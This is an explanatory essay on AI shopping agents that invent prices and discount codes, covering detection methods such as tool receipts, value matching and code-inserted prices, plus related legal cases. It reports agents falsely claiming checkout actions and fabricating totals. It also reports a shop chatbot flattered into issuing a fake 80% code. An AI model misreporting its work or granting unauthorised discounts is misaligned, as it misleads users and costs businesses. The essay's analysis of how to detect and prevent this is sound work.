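The Universal Verifier rejected about a third of the successful runs in both labelled sets. Its creators traced many such errors in early versions to criteria that the user had never asked for. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and look up songs by the performers on Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required ticket prices and links, so the run earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without those criteria, the run earned 5 out of 6 and passed. A verifier could similarly reject a correct price from Tarnside because the agent didn't mention the returns policy.

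Rigid rules cause the same problem. Under WebJudge's instructions for Xue and colleagues' tasks, an agent fails if it types all the requirements into a search box when it should have set filters, even if the search finds the right product. With more general instructions, WebJudge on o4-mini still passed only 47.8% of the successful runs in AgentRewardBench, although 82.0% of the runs it passed were successful.

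Verdicts can also vary by chance. When an AI agent tried to improve the Universal Verifier's instructions, the kappa for identical instructions ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, because the verifier wrote somewhat different criteria each time. Rosset and colleagues' remedy is to repeat the final scoring steps and take a majority vote. This adds to the cost and doesn't help if the criteria are wrong.

If the verifier judged each claim separately instead of the whole run, it would discard less good work. It could accept the £100 that the agent saw on Tarnside's page and reject only the £85 that the agent didn't see anywhere.

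## Checks before the answer reaches the user

Verifiers that check finished runs can need dozens of model calls, and the shopper may act on the answer before the verifier finishes. Some checks that need less computation run while the agent is still working, or just before its answer appears. In the earlier example of a false report, the agent has never opened Tarnside's basket but is about to send "I applied RUN15 at checkout, and the total is £85."

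### Tool receipts

Each request that the model sends to the agent's software, such as "open this page", is a tool call. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the software write a receipt for every call, which the model can cite but can't forge. It works like this:

1. The software makes the call. It records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as prices, along with a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
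2. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.
3. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and labels each claim with a receipt and a type, such as direct output, inference, absence ("I found no codes") or no evidence.
4. A program looks up each receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.
5. The user gets the answer with a trust level beside each claim or paragraph.

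The shoe run has two receipts, one with the £100 price and one with RUN15 and its 15% discount. If the model cites a third receipt for the checkout, the program finds that it doesn't exist. If the model cites the coupon page, the program doesn't find £85 among the recorded facts. The model could label £85 an inference, which might pass because the program checks only that an inference's premises exist. The user would at least learn that the agent had worked out the total rather than read it at the shop.

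The signature matters less than the software keeping its own log. In Basu's published formula, the signature covers the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the result count or the key facts, which the program compares with the answer. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change a price without invalidating the signature. The model can't edit the receipts, so this gap wouldn't help it pass off an invented price.

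Basu tested the method on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages. He made two thirds of them by inserting an error into a correct answer. The table gives the detection rate for each kind of error, with an equivalent from Tarnside.

| Inserted error | Equivalent at Tarnside | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | "I entered RUN15 at checkout" | 94.2 |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | "The coupon page lists no codes" | 91.3 |
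| A wrong fact | "The shoes cost £90" | 89.1 |
| A wrong count | "The page lists five codes", when it lists three | 87.6 |
| An inference presented as a fact | "The page says the shoes suit beginners" | 82.3 |
| A source the agent never opened | "According to Tarnside's returns page" | 78.4 |

The overall detection rate was 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the clean answers and a delay of about 12 milliseconds. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the replies caught 45% of the errors and took several seconds. The 91% may be slightly too high. The benchmark has 200 examples of each of the six kinds of error, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six detection rates, which is 87%.

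Even though the method catches 91% of fabrications, how often its warnings are right depends on how often agents make things up. If 100 of 1,000 answers contain a fabrication, the method flags 91 of them and 36 clean answers, so most warnings are right. If only 10 contain one, it flags about 9 of them and 40 clean answers, so more than four in five warnings are false alarms.

Receipts also work better with some tools than with others. An email search returns structured fields that a program can copy into a receipt. A screenshot of Tarnside's page is an image, so the receipt can prove that the agent received it, but another program has to read the price from it.

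### Matching values to tool outputs

Errors that a researcher inserts may be easier to catch than the ones agents make. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied errors that agents made themselves in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They deliberately broke the tools of four agents that worked with files, databases and a local web server, and recorded 2,100 runs with broken tools. In 17.3% of these runs, the agent stated a false or unsupported result as fact.

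They then added a check before delivery. Code picks out the main values in the answer and searches the tool outputs for them. If it finds none of them, it sends the answer back with an instruction, and the agent may revise it once. For sums, averages and counts, the code also redoes the calculation. A second, stronger model intervenes when the agent goes wrong during the run, and checks that the final answer addresses the question. With all of these measures, and partly because of the second model, fabrications fell to 10.8% of runs and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

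In an early version, Kaynar and colleagues had the second model decide whether an answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Searching for a value in the outputs is a much narrower task that code can do reliably.

The search is also easy to pass. The code flags an answer only if none of its main values appears in any output, so "RUN15 brings the £100 shoes down to £85" could pass just because £100 appears in one. A stricter version would look for every amount and require the agent to show how it calculated any amount that wasn't on a page.

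When a tool returned only part of the data without an error message, the check reduced false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000, when the full table came to $48,750. By the test of support, this answer isn't a fabrication, since the agent added up the rows it had. The same would happen at Tarnside if the coupon page stopped loading after "15% off" and before "on orders over £120". Telling the agents never to invent a value didn't help with these faults, because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

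### Five checks for agents that leave no receipts

A company that uses another company's agent may get only the finished answer, with no access to the tool calls. For this case, Basu proposes five checks, which together add 200 to 500 milliseconds:

1. Check the format. A price has to be a number in a known currency. "£85" passes.
2. Re-open every link. The product page and the coupon page both exist, but neither contains £85 or any sign of a checkout. If the agent cites a confirmation page that it made up, the link fails.
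3. Repeat the calculations. Taking 15% off £100 does give £85, so the sum passes. The delivery charge was never part of it.
4. Compare the dates. This would catch a code that expired last month, provided the page gives the date. It has no bearing on the £85.
5. Ask a second source. A price-comparison service could confirm the £100, but it has no record of what this user's basket costs.

So only the second check has a fair chance of stopping the false total, and only if the program compares the pages with the claim instead of testing whether the links open. Of the five checks, Basu gives a result only for this one, which caught 78.4% of invented links.

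Re-opening links works well for the narrower problem of dead links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the links that ten AI systems cited had probably never existed. They then gave three models a link checker to use before answering. The share of dead links fell from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.1, they report a fall from 16.0% to 0.6%, but they also class 1.8% of its final links as probably invented, which is inconsistent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. Software that removes failed links automatically would avoid this problem.

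Between 10% and 20% of links stayed unresolved because they led to paywalls, blocks against automated visitors or unclear replies. Most of those the researchers tried again in a real browser worked. To tell an invented link from a dead one, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same method and treats a link without an archived copy as likely, rather than certainly, invented. This caution is especially important for shops, because a shop like Tarnside may put up a product page in spring and delete it in autumn without the archive ever copying it.

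### Letting code write the price

Another approach is to stop the model from writing prices at all. The model may choose the product and explain the choice, while ordinary code inserts the price, its source and the time. For the shoes, it could work as follows:

1. The software fetches Tarnside's page and stores a record with the product, the size, the price of £100, the address and the time, 10:42.
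2. The model writes, "The best match is the Tarnside shoe, at PRICE-1."
3. The code replaces PRICE-1 with "£100 (Tarnside's product page, 10:42 today)".
4. A second piece of code rejects any answer in which the model typed an amount itself.
5. If the page didn't load, the code writes "price unavailable".

The agent can't send its £85 total under this design because no record contains that figure. To give a total, the software would need a record from the basket.

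In *LLM grounding tutorial*, Tripathi (2026) built an agent of this kind for Apify, which sells web data and the tool that fetched the prices. His tests, published on 3 November 2026, show why he did not let the model handle the figures. He compared models' answers with the live prices of 15 products from Amazon, Walmart, Best Buy, Target and smaller shops. From memory, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 2 of the 15 exactly right. For a Kindle Paperwhite that cost $199.99, a model without tools could answer $159.99, the old launch price. With built-in web search, the models got more prices exactly right, but every run still included wrong ones, each with a link to a source.

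Apify profits if developers decide that they need live data, and 15 products is a small sample. A price also counted as wrong even if it was off by a cent. However, a separate scraping service returned the same prices as Apify's tool, so there is little reason to doubt the prices used for comparison.

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, lets the model write numbers but has other code decide which of them to mark as verified. The model attaches the identifier of a stored record to each number, and the code that displays the answer compares the two. The developer sets how closely they must match. For a number with a qualifier such as "about", the displayed value v passes if

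|v − v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|),

where v* is the stored value, δ is a fixed allowance and ρ is a proportional one. Suppose the basket page showed £89.99, with allowances of 50p and 1%. The larger allowance is 90p, so "about £90" passes and "about £85" fails.

A number without an identifier still appears, but without a mark. This is a weaker safeguard than blocking the number, because the user has to notice that the mark is missing. The model can't add a mark by writing "verified" in its answer, since the display code ignores such text.

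Both designs protect the number but let the model write the sentence around it. *AgenticShop* (2026) describes web agents that took a price from a neighbouring product on the page. If Tarnside's page also advertises a £70 pair under "You may also like", the model could select that record while describing the £100 shoes, and the code would insert £70. It is safer for the code to insert the product's name and size along with the price.

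### Trying the code at checkout

None of these checks can establish that RUN15 works, because the list of valid codes is in Tarnside's own system. A coupon page is at best a report about that list, and a second page may have copied the first. The coupon company SimplyCodes reports that 26.2% of codes failed in the 78.8 million live tests it ran in 2024 and 2025. The only conclusive test is to enter the code with the shoes in the basket and see whether the shop accepts it.

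An agent can do this by typing the code into the checkout page, or through a direct connection if the shop offers one. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Discount Extension* (2026) describes such a connection. The protocol is a standard for exchanging checkout data between shops and the services that shop for users. The agent's software submits the code, and the shop returns the discounts it has applied and the reasons for any rejection. For the shoes, the shop would return RUN15 with a discount of 1,500 pence, and a total of 8,999 pence with delivery. Software could insert that total directly into the answer.

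A rejected code may still be valid. Google's *Promo codes and discounts overview* lists six standard reasons a shop can give for rejecting a code: it has expired, the shop does not recognise it, the user must log in, the customer is not eligible, it clashes with another discount, or it is already in use. An agent that tests RUN15 without logging in could wrongly report that a valid code does not work. An accepted code is confirmed only for that basket and that customer at that moment. A draft of the UCP standard also lets an agent test codes in the basket, but the total there is an estimate, and the shop can still drop the code at checkout.

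Testing one code that the agent found on a page costs a shop very little beyond the discount. But OWASP, a security organisation, lists the mass guessing of coupon and voucher codes in its catalogue of automated threats, as *OAT-002 Token Cracking*. A shop cannot easily tell a helpful agent trying WELCOME10, RUN10 and SPRING10 from an attacker, and may block both.

The larger cost comes when a service shares the codes that worked. Honey, a browser extension owned by PayPal, tries codes automatically at checkout. The YouTuber MegaLag alleged that it had cost shops money by spreading unauthorised codes (Fortune, 2024). According to PPC Land, a follow-up investigation in December 2025 found that Honey sent codes to its servers as soon as shoppers typed them, before asking permission to share them. The head of Made In Cookware complained to Honey that a private friends-and-family code had become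 public this way and lost his company revenue.

Checking the final total takes users' time and reduces their privacy. The agent may need their address and login, and a service that watches checkouts can learn a great deal about them. The same investigation described more than 2,000 pages of web activity that Honey had collected on one user between February and May 2020. An agent with a payment method must also stop before the final button, or it will place the order.

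### What a passed check leaves open

A receipt proves that a page contained a claim, but the claim may be false. In F-Secure's test, ChatGPT correctly repeated a scammer's "retirement sale" price of $59.99 for a sweater. That answer would have earned a valid receipt, and software that inserted the price directly would have inserted the same figure. The checkout test also fails here, because a fake shop can accept any discount code. Basu found that claims with his highest trust level were correct 98.7% of the time, and that most of the exceptions came from tools that had returned wrong data. His tools were simulated, and presumably returned false data less often than the worst online shops do.

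A second visit can also show a different price from the one an agent correctly reported. UCP's draft allows automatic discounts that depend on the contents of the basket or the type of customer. An agent logged in as a returning customer might be shown £100, while a checking program visiting as a new customer is shown £110. Both read their page correctly, but the difference makes the agent's price look invented. A checker should therefore visit with the same country, login and basket where it can, and otherwise rely on the saved record of the agent's visit.

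When a check fails, the software can block the whole answer or have the agent rewrite it. Blocking it would discard the £100 price, which the agent did find. A rewrite is more useful, provided it goes through the same checks, because the agent could replace the £85 total with another guess. A good rewrite would keep the £100 price, describe the discount code RUN15 as untested and give no total.

### What a user can check in a minute

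AIBuilder Marketplace advises software buyers to treat a price from an AI system as "a lead, not a quote". The same advice suits a shopper, who can follow up the lead on the shop's own site:

1. Open the shop by typing an address you already trust, because the agent's link may be invented or lead to an impostor.
2. Find the exact shoes and choose the size, then compare the price.
3. Add them to the basket, paste in the code and wait for the discount to appear as its own line.
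4. Enter the delivery address and read the total before paying. At Tarnside, this is where £85 becomes £89.99.

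## What happens to people who act on an invented offer

Most invented offers do the shopper little harm. Suppose a search assistant recommends the code WELCOME10 for the £100 running shoes, and Tarnside has never issued such a code. The checkout rejects it and the shoes still cost £100. The shopper has lost a minute or two but no money, because the £10 discount never existed.

A wrong price can cost more because people use prices to decide where to buy. Suppose an agent reports a total of £85 at Tarnside, while another shop sells the same shoes for £88 including delivery. The user goes to Tarnside, finds that the total is £89.99, and pays it to avoid starting again. The agent was wrong by £4.99, but the user pays only £1.99 more than at the other shop. Even an error of $300, the median in Product.ai's study, costs nothing if the user notices it before paying and can still buy elsewhere.

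An error is harder to discover when the quoted price is too high, because a shopper who gives up on a shop over the quote never sees the real price there. One assistant in the Which? test quoted air fryer prices £20 above the real ones.

Losses can grow when the agent completes the purchase itself, because the user may never check the price. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, warns in its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that fabricated information could become costly when agents act on their own, particularly if they make payments or change contracts. Suppose an agent moves its user from a phone contract at £20 a month to a two-year contract at £25, because it made up a price of £15 for the new one. The user pays £120 more over the two years than under the old contract. A confirmation step like the one in OpenAI's wallet would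 prevent this, provided it shows the seller's actual price and the user reads it.

### Customers demand deals a pizzeria never offered

A business can lose more than any single shopper, because the same invented offer can reach many of its customers. In August 2025, customers of Stefanina's, a family restaurant in Wentzville, Missouri, called about invented specials they had found in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates for some searches. One was a second pizza for $4 with the purchase of a first, and another was a large pizza for the price of a small. In WSB-TV's *Restaurant is fighting fake deals generated by Google AI*, Eva Gannon, whose family owns the restaurant, said of the $4 pizza, "We've never offered that special."

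On 12 August, the restaurant asked customers on Facebook to check its own page or website for specials instead of using Google AI. According to First Alert 4's *Please do not use Google AI to find out our specials* (2025), the restaurant complained in the post of "angry customers yelling at our employees" and said it would not honour the specials. Google did not respond to either broadcaster. Its guide to the feature warns that the AI can make mistakes.

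Neither report establishes where the specials came from. Google's system may have made them up, or it may have copied another restaurant's offer and attached it to Stefanina's. Either way, the restaurant can pay for a discount it never offered or turn away a customer who came in expecting one.

In a survey of 1,046 online shoppers in the US and UK, 58% said they blame the retailer or brand when an AI recommendation contains wrong product information, and 16% said they would avoid the product entirely after a bad recommendation (Briggs, 2026, *New Rithum research*). Rithum sells software to retailers and benefits if they worry about being blamed, and shoppers may not act as they say they would. Still, the result fits what happened at Stefanina's, where customers shouted at the staff and not at Google.

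### How wrong advice affects trust

A European experiment offers better evidence about how shoppers react. Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest and two colleagues published it on 17 August 2026. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes its design and results.

The researchers first interviewed 25 consumers in 15 European countries who had come across wrong AI output while shopping online. Drawing on the interviews, they designed an experiment and recruited 590 English-speaking consumers from the same places. Everyone read a brief story about shopping with an AI assistant. In one version the assistant's advice about a product was correct, and in the other it was hallucinated. The researchers also showed some people a notice meant to make the system more transparent.

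The researchers then measured how far the assistant fell short of participants' expectations. The average score was 4.48 for the hallucinated recommendation and 2.18 for the accurate one, a large effect size.

Wrong advice affected buying intentions less directly. Participants who felt more let down were more sceptical and more inclined to check the assistant's advice. They also rated the assistant as less competent and adjusted their trust in it more. Those who adjusted their trust more had weaker intentions to keep using the assistant or buy the product, and were more likely to criticise it to others. Once the researchers accounted for trust, wrong advice had no significant direct effect on these intentions.

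This fits the idea that wrong advice loses sales by damaging trust, but the experiment can't prove it. The researchers controlled which recommendation people read, not how much trust each person lost. Some participants may have lost more trust and been less interested in buying because they were warier of AI from the start.

The transparency notice did not significantly reduce the feeling of being let down. This is unsurprising, since a wrong specification is still wrong when people know it came from an AI system. The people interviewed generally cared more about changes that would stop the error from recurring than about apologies and explanations. The researchers recommend giving assistants approved product records to consult, having them disclose uncertainty, and offering access to a person, but they did not test these remedies against one another.

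The participants were volunteers recruited online, in uneven numbers from each country. They reported their intentions about an imagined purchase, so the 4.48 and 2.18 can't show how many sales a real shop would lose. An error can reduce shoppers' trust only if they discover it. They find out within seconds that a discount code doesn't work but may never notice an overstated price, so companies have more commercial reason to fix invented codes than overstated prices.

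### What the tribunal decided in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on who must bear a shopper's loss concerns a store chatbot, the kind a business runs on its own site.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, quotes the chatbot's reply from a screenshot. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply also linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel.

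Moffatt bought a full-price ticket for the next day and later another for the journey home, then applied for the reduced rate within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that causes them a loss. Moffatt had to establish five things:

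1. **Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.** It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. **The information was untrue or misleading.** The chatbot's reply conflicted with the airline's own policy page.
3. **Air Canada was careless.** It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
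4. **Moffatt reasonably relied on the reply.** A customer had no reason to know that the policy page was right and the chatbot wrong.
5. **Moffatt lost money as a result.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers replied that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is Rivers's description of what the argument implied, though many later accounts attribute it to the airline.

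Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. On the decision's own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88, which is C$20 higher. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, but Rivers used a total of C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36. He also put the reduced outbound fare at C$474.23 with charges and tax, but the amounts he lists add up to C$464.23.

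### Why the ruling doesn't make every chatbot offer binding

AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online, quasi-judicial body for certain claims of up to C$5,000. Other courts may find its decisions persuasive but don't have to follow them.

Rivers also did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. A misrepresentation claim compensates the customer for being misled, while a contract claim gives the customer what the other side promised. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, a law firm's note on the case, therefore goes too far when it concludes that a company "will most likely be bound by the chatbot's advice". Rivers measured Moffatt's loss as the price paid minus the market value, and took the reduced fare as the market value, so in this case the result was about the same as keeping the chatbot's promise.

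The two kinds of claim can produce very different results for a made-up discount. Suppose Tarnside's own chatbot promises money off the shoes, the customer pays £100 expecting a refund of the difference, and Tarnside refuses. The table leaves out delivery.

| Chatbot's promise | What the shoes are worth elsewhere | Customer's claim if the promise is binding | Customer's claim by Rivers's measure |
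|---|---|---|---|
| 10% off | £100 | £10 | £0 |
| 10% off | £92 | £10 | £8 |
| 80% off | £100 | £80 | £0 |

Air Canada's bereavement fare existed, but the chatbot was wrong about when customers could apply for it. The saving from an invented discount code was usually never available to anyone, so a customer who pays the normal price may have no loss to claim.

A better-prepared defence might also have changed the result. Air Canada said that its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, protected it, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers found the defence unproven. Another company could produce its terms and argue that they warned the customer.

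The case isn't clear evidence of AI fabrication either, because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. A language model might have made up the 90-day rule, or the chatbot might have repeated an incorrect reply written by an employee. Rivers didn't need to decide which, because the airline was responsible for the words on its website however they got there.

### An 80% discount after an hour of conversation

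A dispute in the UK in early 2026 was more like the cases where shoppers encounter invented discount codes. The owner of a small online shop described it anonymously on Reddit and asked for legal advice. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* quotes the post.

The shop used a chatbot to answer questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., when the owner was away. It could help customers navigate the site, take their contact details and register orders. The owner said it had worked well for more than six months before a customer spent an hour talking to it. The customer got it to show its skill with percentages, moved on to discounts on a theoretical order, and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot produced a fake code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

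The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The shop's system did not accept the code, so the customer wrote it in the order's comments and asked for the discount there. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* reports that the customer also paid a deposit. When the owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to sue. The owner later reported refunding the money.

If the goods normally cost £8,000, the discount would have been worth £6,400, and the customer would have paid £1,600. After the refund, the customer did not get the bargain but, as far as the account shows, lost no money.

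The story comes from one anonymous account by a person with an interest in the outcome. The customer might describe the same hour as ordinary haggling. No court considered the dispute, so the story is useful for testing legal arguments but is not evidence of how a judge would rule.

### Does a chatbot's promise bind the shop?

Hinojosa argues that businesses should stand behind their chatbots' promises, and bases the argument on apparent authority. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer permits. Apparent authority covers what the employer's conduct leads customers to believe the employee may do, even if the employer has privately forbidden it. Applied to an invented discount, the argument needs three premises:

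1. The chatbot speaks for the shop.
2. The customer reasonably believes that it can grant the discount.
3. The chatbot makes a definite offer, and the customer accepts it.

If all three are true, the shop owes the discount even though nobody there approved it.

**The chatbot speaks for the shop.** A shop puts the chatbot on its own site, brands it and tells customers to ask it questions. It would be odd for the shop to accept the resulting sales and disown the answers. Hinojosa argues that existing doctrine already covers chatbots without treating them as legal persons, in reply to the possible objection that a chatbot can't be anyone's agent in law because it isn't a person. Rivers avoided that question by treating the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website.

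A stronger objection is that a chatbot that speaks for a shop on some matters doesn't necessarily speak for it on all of them. A customer can rely on a sales assistant's answer about delivery without assuming that the assistant may sell the goods at a fifth of their price. Apparent authority also has to come from what the shop does, so the chatbot's own claim that it can approve 80% off isn't enough. The UK owner had let the chatbot register orders, which helps the customer's case a little, but registering an order is very different from setting its price.

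A shop could state the assistant's limits in a notice beside the chat window, such as "This assistant can't offer discounts." Hinojosa objects to boilerplate disclaimers, arguing that they undermine the reliance that the shop itself invites. Her objection is convincing for a general warning in the terms and conditions that answers may be wrong, but weaker for a short, specific notice that the customer reads before asking for a discount.

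**The customer reasonably believes it.** Whether this premise holds depends heavily on the size of the discount and how the customer got it. Many shops give new customers 10% off, so someone who receives WELCOME10 from Tarnside's chatbot has little reason to doubt it. An 80% discount on an £8,000 order should make almost anyone suspicious. Under English contract law, a buyer generally cannot enforce a price they know the seller offered by mistake.

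The UK customer had other warning signs. The chatbot raised the discount when flattered, and the shop's system then refused the code. Hinojosa writes that consumers can't tell which of a chatbot's promises the business has authorised. That was true of Moffatt, who asked an ordinary question and got a plausible answer, but it is hard to say the same of the UK customer, who had spent an hour pushing the discount up.

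Bad faith is a separate objection. Customers may bargain with a chatbot, as they would with a person, without being dishonest. But a customer who deliberately exploits a fault in the software isn't relying on the promise. Moneywise's *How's that my fault?* warns that companies may use underhanded behaviour in a chat against the customer. The UK owner's account suggests such behaviour, but only a transcript could show whether the customer was exploiting a weakness or just accepting what seemed to be a generous offer.

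**The customer accepts a definite offer.** "This code takes 80% off your order" is specific enough to accept, but "We sometimes have discounts" is too vague. In English law, however, a customer who orders from an online shop usually makes the offer, which the shop can accept or refuse. On that view, the UK owner refused an offer to buy at 80% off. The customer could argue that the shop had accepted by taking a deposit. The shop could reply that its system took the deposit on an order at the normal price, with a request for a discount in the comments.

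A dispute in Utah meets all three premises much better. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reported that Robert Brown asked his home warranty company to replace a failing air conditioner. He rejected a proposal that would have cost him $1,800 and asked for the maximum payout of $3,000. The chatbot replied that the company would pay him the $3,000. Brown believed he was dealing with a person. By his account, his contract already provided for a cash payment in place of a repair, so the promise was well within what a representative might agree to.

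The company at first refused to pay and blamed its new AI system. It honoured the promise after KSL contacted it, so no court ruled on Brown's case either.

Hinojosa also argues on practical grounds that businesses should bear these losses because they are best placed to prevent them. They choose the chatbot, set its limits and can monitor what it tells customers. She answers the objection that liability will slow innovation by saying that it gives companies a reason to improve their chatbots. Her argument is persuasive even in the UK case, since the owner could have stopped the chatbot from issuing codes. But a rule that enforced every promise would reward people for finding badly protected chatbots and getting absurd discounts from them. A better rule would make shops honour plausible offers that customers accept in good faith, and let shops cancel and refund other orders.

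### What regulators expect of businesses

Regulators have been firmer than the courts about who is responsible for what a chatbot says. Katie Hass, director of the Utah Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that a company is ultimately responsible for what its representatives say, and that a robot can be a representative in most circumstances. "'The chatbot did it' is not going to be an excuse," she said. She was speaking about deceptive practices. The division examines each complaint on its merits, and it did not investigate Brown's case.

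In the UK, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) takes a similar position. Published in March, it makes businesses as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. Several of its instructions would apply directly to Tarnside's chatbot:

- It must answer accurately about prices, products and customers' rights.
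- Prices in marketing must include all unavoidable charges, and offers must be genuine.
- Someone with suitable experience should regularly review its conversations.
- If it makes mistakes, the business must correct them quickly.

A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but it describes how the CMA interprets consumer law, which is binding.

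These rules don't automatically give a shopper the discount. Even if a regulator fines Tarnside for misleading its customers, a customer could still fail to prove that they had a contract for 80% off. But a single investigation by a regulator can deal with thousands of small losses that nobody would take to court individually.

### When the shop said nothing

The first premise of the apparent-authority argument fails when a search assistant or the user's own agent invents the discount code, because Tarnside did not choose the system, give it instructions or present it to customers as its own. This is so even if the offer was definite and the user reasonably believed it. Rivers held Air Canada responsible for words on its own website, so that reasoning doesn't help the user either.

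Stefanina's therefore had a strong case for refusing to honour Google's specials. It had not made the offers and, as it pointed out in its post, could not control what Google displayed. A business that knows about a false offer may still make a commercial decision to honour it and keep the customer.

Any claim would be against the company that provides the AI system. The five parts of Moffatt's claim show how difficult such a claim could be to win, although courts in other countries may apply different tests. The false information is easy to prove if the user has saved the answer. The duty of care is less certain, because the provider isn't selling the shoes. The provider can also argue that it warned users about mistakes and that they should have checked. The user also has to show a loss, and someone whose code failed before they paid has almost none.

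The provider's terms of use may tell users to verify important information, or limit what the provider has to pay when an answer is wrong, but they don't necessarily settle whether it is liable. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) stated that consumer protection law applies to such products. Under that law, what the provider tells consumers must be clear and not misleading, and its terms must be fair.

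It seems fair for a search assistant's terms to ask users to confirm a price before they buy. The same term is harder to defend when a provider advertises that its agent will handle the whole purchase, because users pay for the service to avoid that work. The advertising could also support a legal claim. *LLM let you down?*, by the law firm CMS, discusses compensation for companies that bought AI tools after sellers exaggerated the tools' abilities or played down their known limits. A consumer might make a similar complaint if a provider advertised "tested discount codes" and its agent had tested none.

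The CMA's March guidance includes an example close to a shopping agent, in which a business offers a deal comparison service whose AI agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest match. The CMA expects the results to be accurate, and expects the business to disclose how much of the market it covered, what data it searched and any limits on the results. An agent that reports, "I found this code on one coupon page and haven't tried it at checkout," gives the user much of that information. An agent that makes up a code and calls it verified gives a false result and misleads the user about how it was obtained.

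If the agent also buys the shoes, apparent authority may work against the user. The agent logs in to the user's account, enters the user's address and pays with the user's money, so Tarnside has good reason to think it acts for the user. If the agent has invented a 15% discount and completes the order at full price, Tarnside has charged what its checkout displayed and can reasonably treat the sale as valid. The user may still be able to return the shoes, because UK rules on online sales let customers change their minds about many goods. Those rules generally don't cover a flight or a hotel room for a fixed date, so an invented fare could cost the user far more than an invented shoe discount.

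Regulators are still working out how existing law applies to such purchases. In the UK, the CMA and the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how current law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what the regulators expect of companies that launch these agents. In the US, Representative Bill Foster asked in June whether the law makes clear enough what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

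Foster was thinking of a market in which agents deal mostly with other agents. There, a user's agent could spend an hour talking Tarnside's chatbot into an 80% discount while the user slept. In the morning the user would find only a completed order and might honestly believe that the shop was having a sale. Whether that belief was reasonable could depend on how the agent got the price, so both the shop and the user would need the full record of the conversation.
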